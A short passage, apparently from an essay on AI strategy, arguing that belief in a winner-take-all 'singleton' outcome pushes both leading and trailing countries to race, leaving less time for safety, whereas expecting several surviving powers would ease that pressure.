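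The belief can push countries that are behind to race as well. If a singleton would probably be bad, a follower with no hope of winning still has a reason to hurry, because a shorter lag gives the leader less time to shut everyone else out. The leader would then race to become the only power and the follower to prevent that, leaving both less time for safety. A country that expected several powers to survive would have less reason to fear falling a few months behind, because it might lose some sales but would expect to keep its independence.
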